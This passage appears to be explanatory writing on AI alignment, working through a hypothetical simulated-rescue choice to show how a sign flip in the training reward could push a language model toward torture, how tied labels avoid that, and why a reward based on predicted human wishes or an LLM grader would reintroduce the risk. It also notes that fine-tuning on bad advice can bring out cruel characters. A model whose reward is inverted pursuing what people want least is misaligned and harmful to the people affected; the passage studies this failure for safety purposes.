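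Suppose a model in a simulated rescue has to choose between two plans. The hostages die under both, but under one they are tortured first. Based on what it has read, the model picks the plan without torture 70% of the time. If the reward for that plan is higher by 2, the training formula from the 2019 experiment, with a penalty weight of 1, raises the share to 95%. If a sign flip reverses the reward during training, the share falls to 24% instead. If both plans get the same label, the share stays at 70% with or without the sign flip. Using one label therefore gives up the improvement but avoids the reversal, and the model keeps the preference it learned from human writing. What it learned there is not always kind, since the same text contains cruel characters that fine-tuning on bad advice can bring out.

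A label that ties torture with death fails if another part of the reward draws on the model's knowledge. Suppose a developer rewards a model for doing whatever it predicts people would want. That prediction includes the full ranking, with torture far below death, so the reward does too, regardless of what the annotators wrote. Reversing the reward would then make the model pursue what it predicts people would want least. A similar problem arises when a second language model grades the answers, because it has also learned about torture and will probably score it lower than death. The developer would have to instruct the grader to score the two equally, and check that it does.
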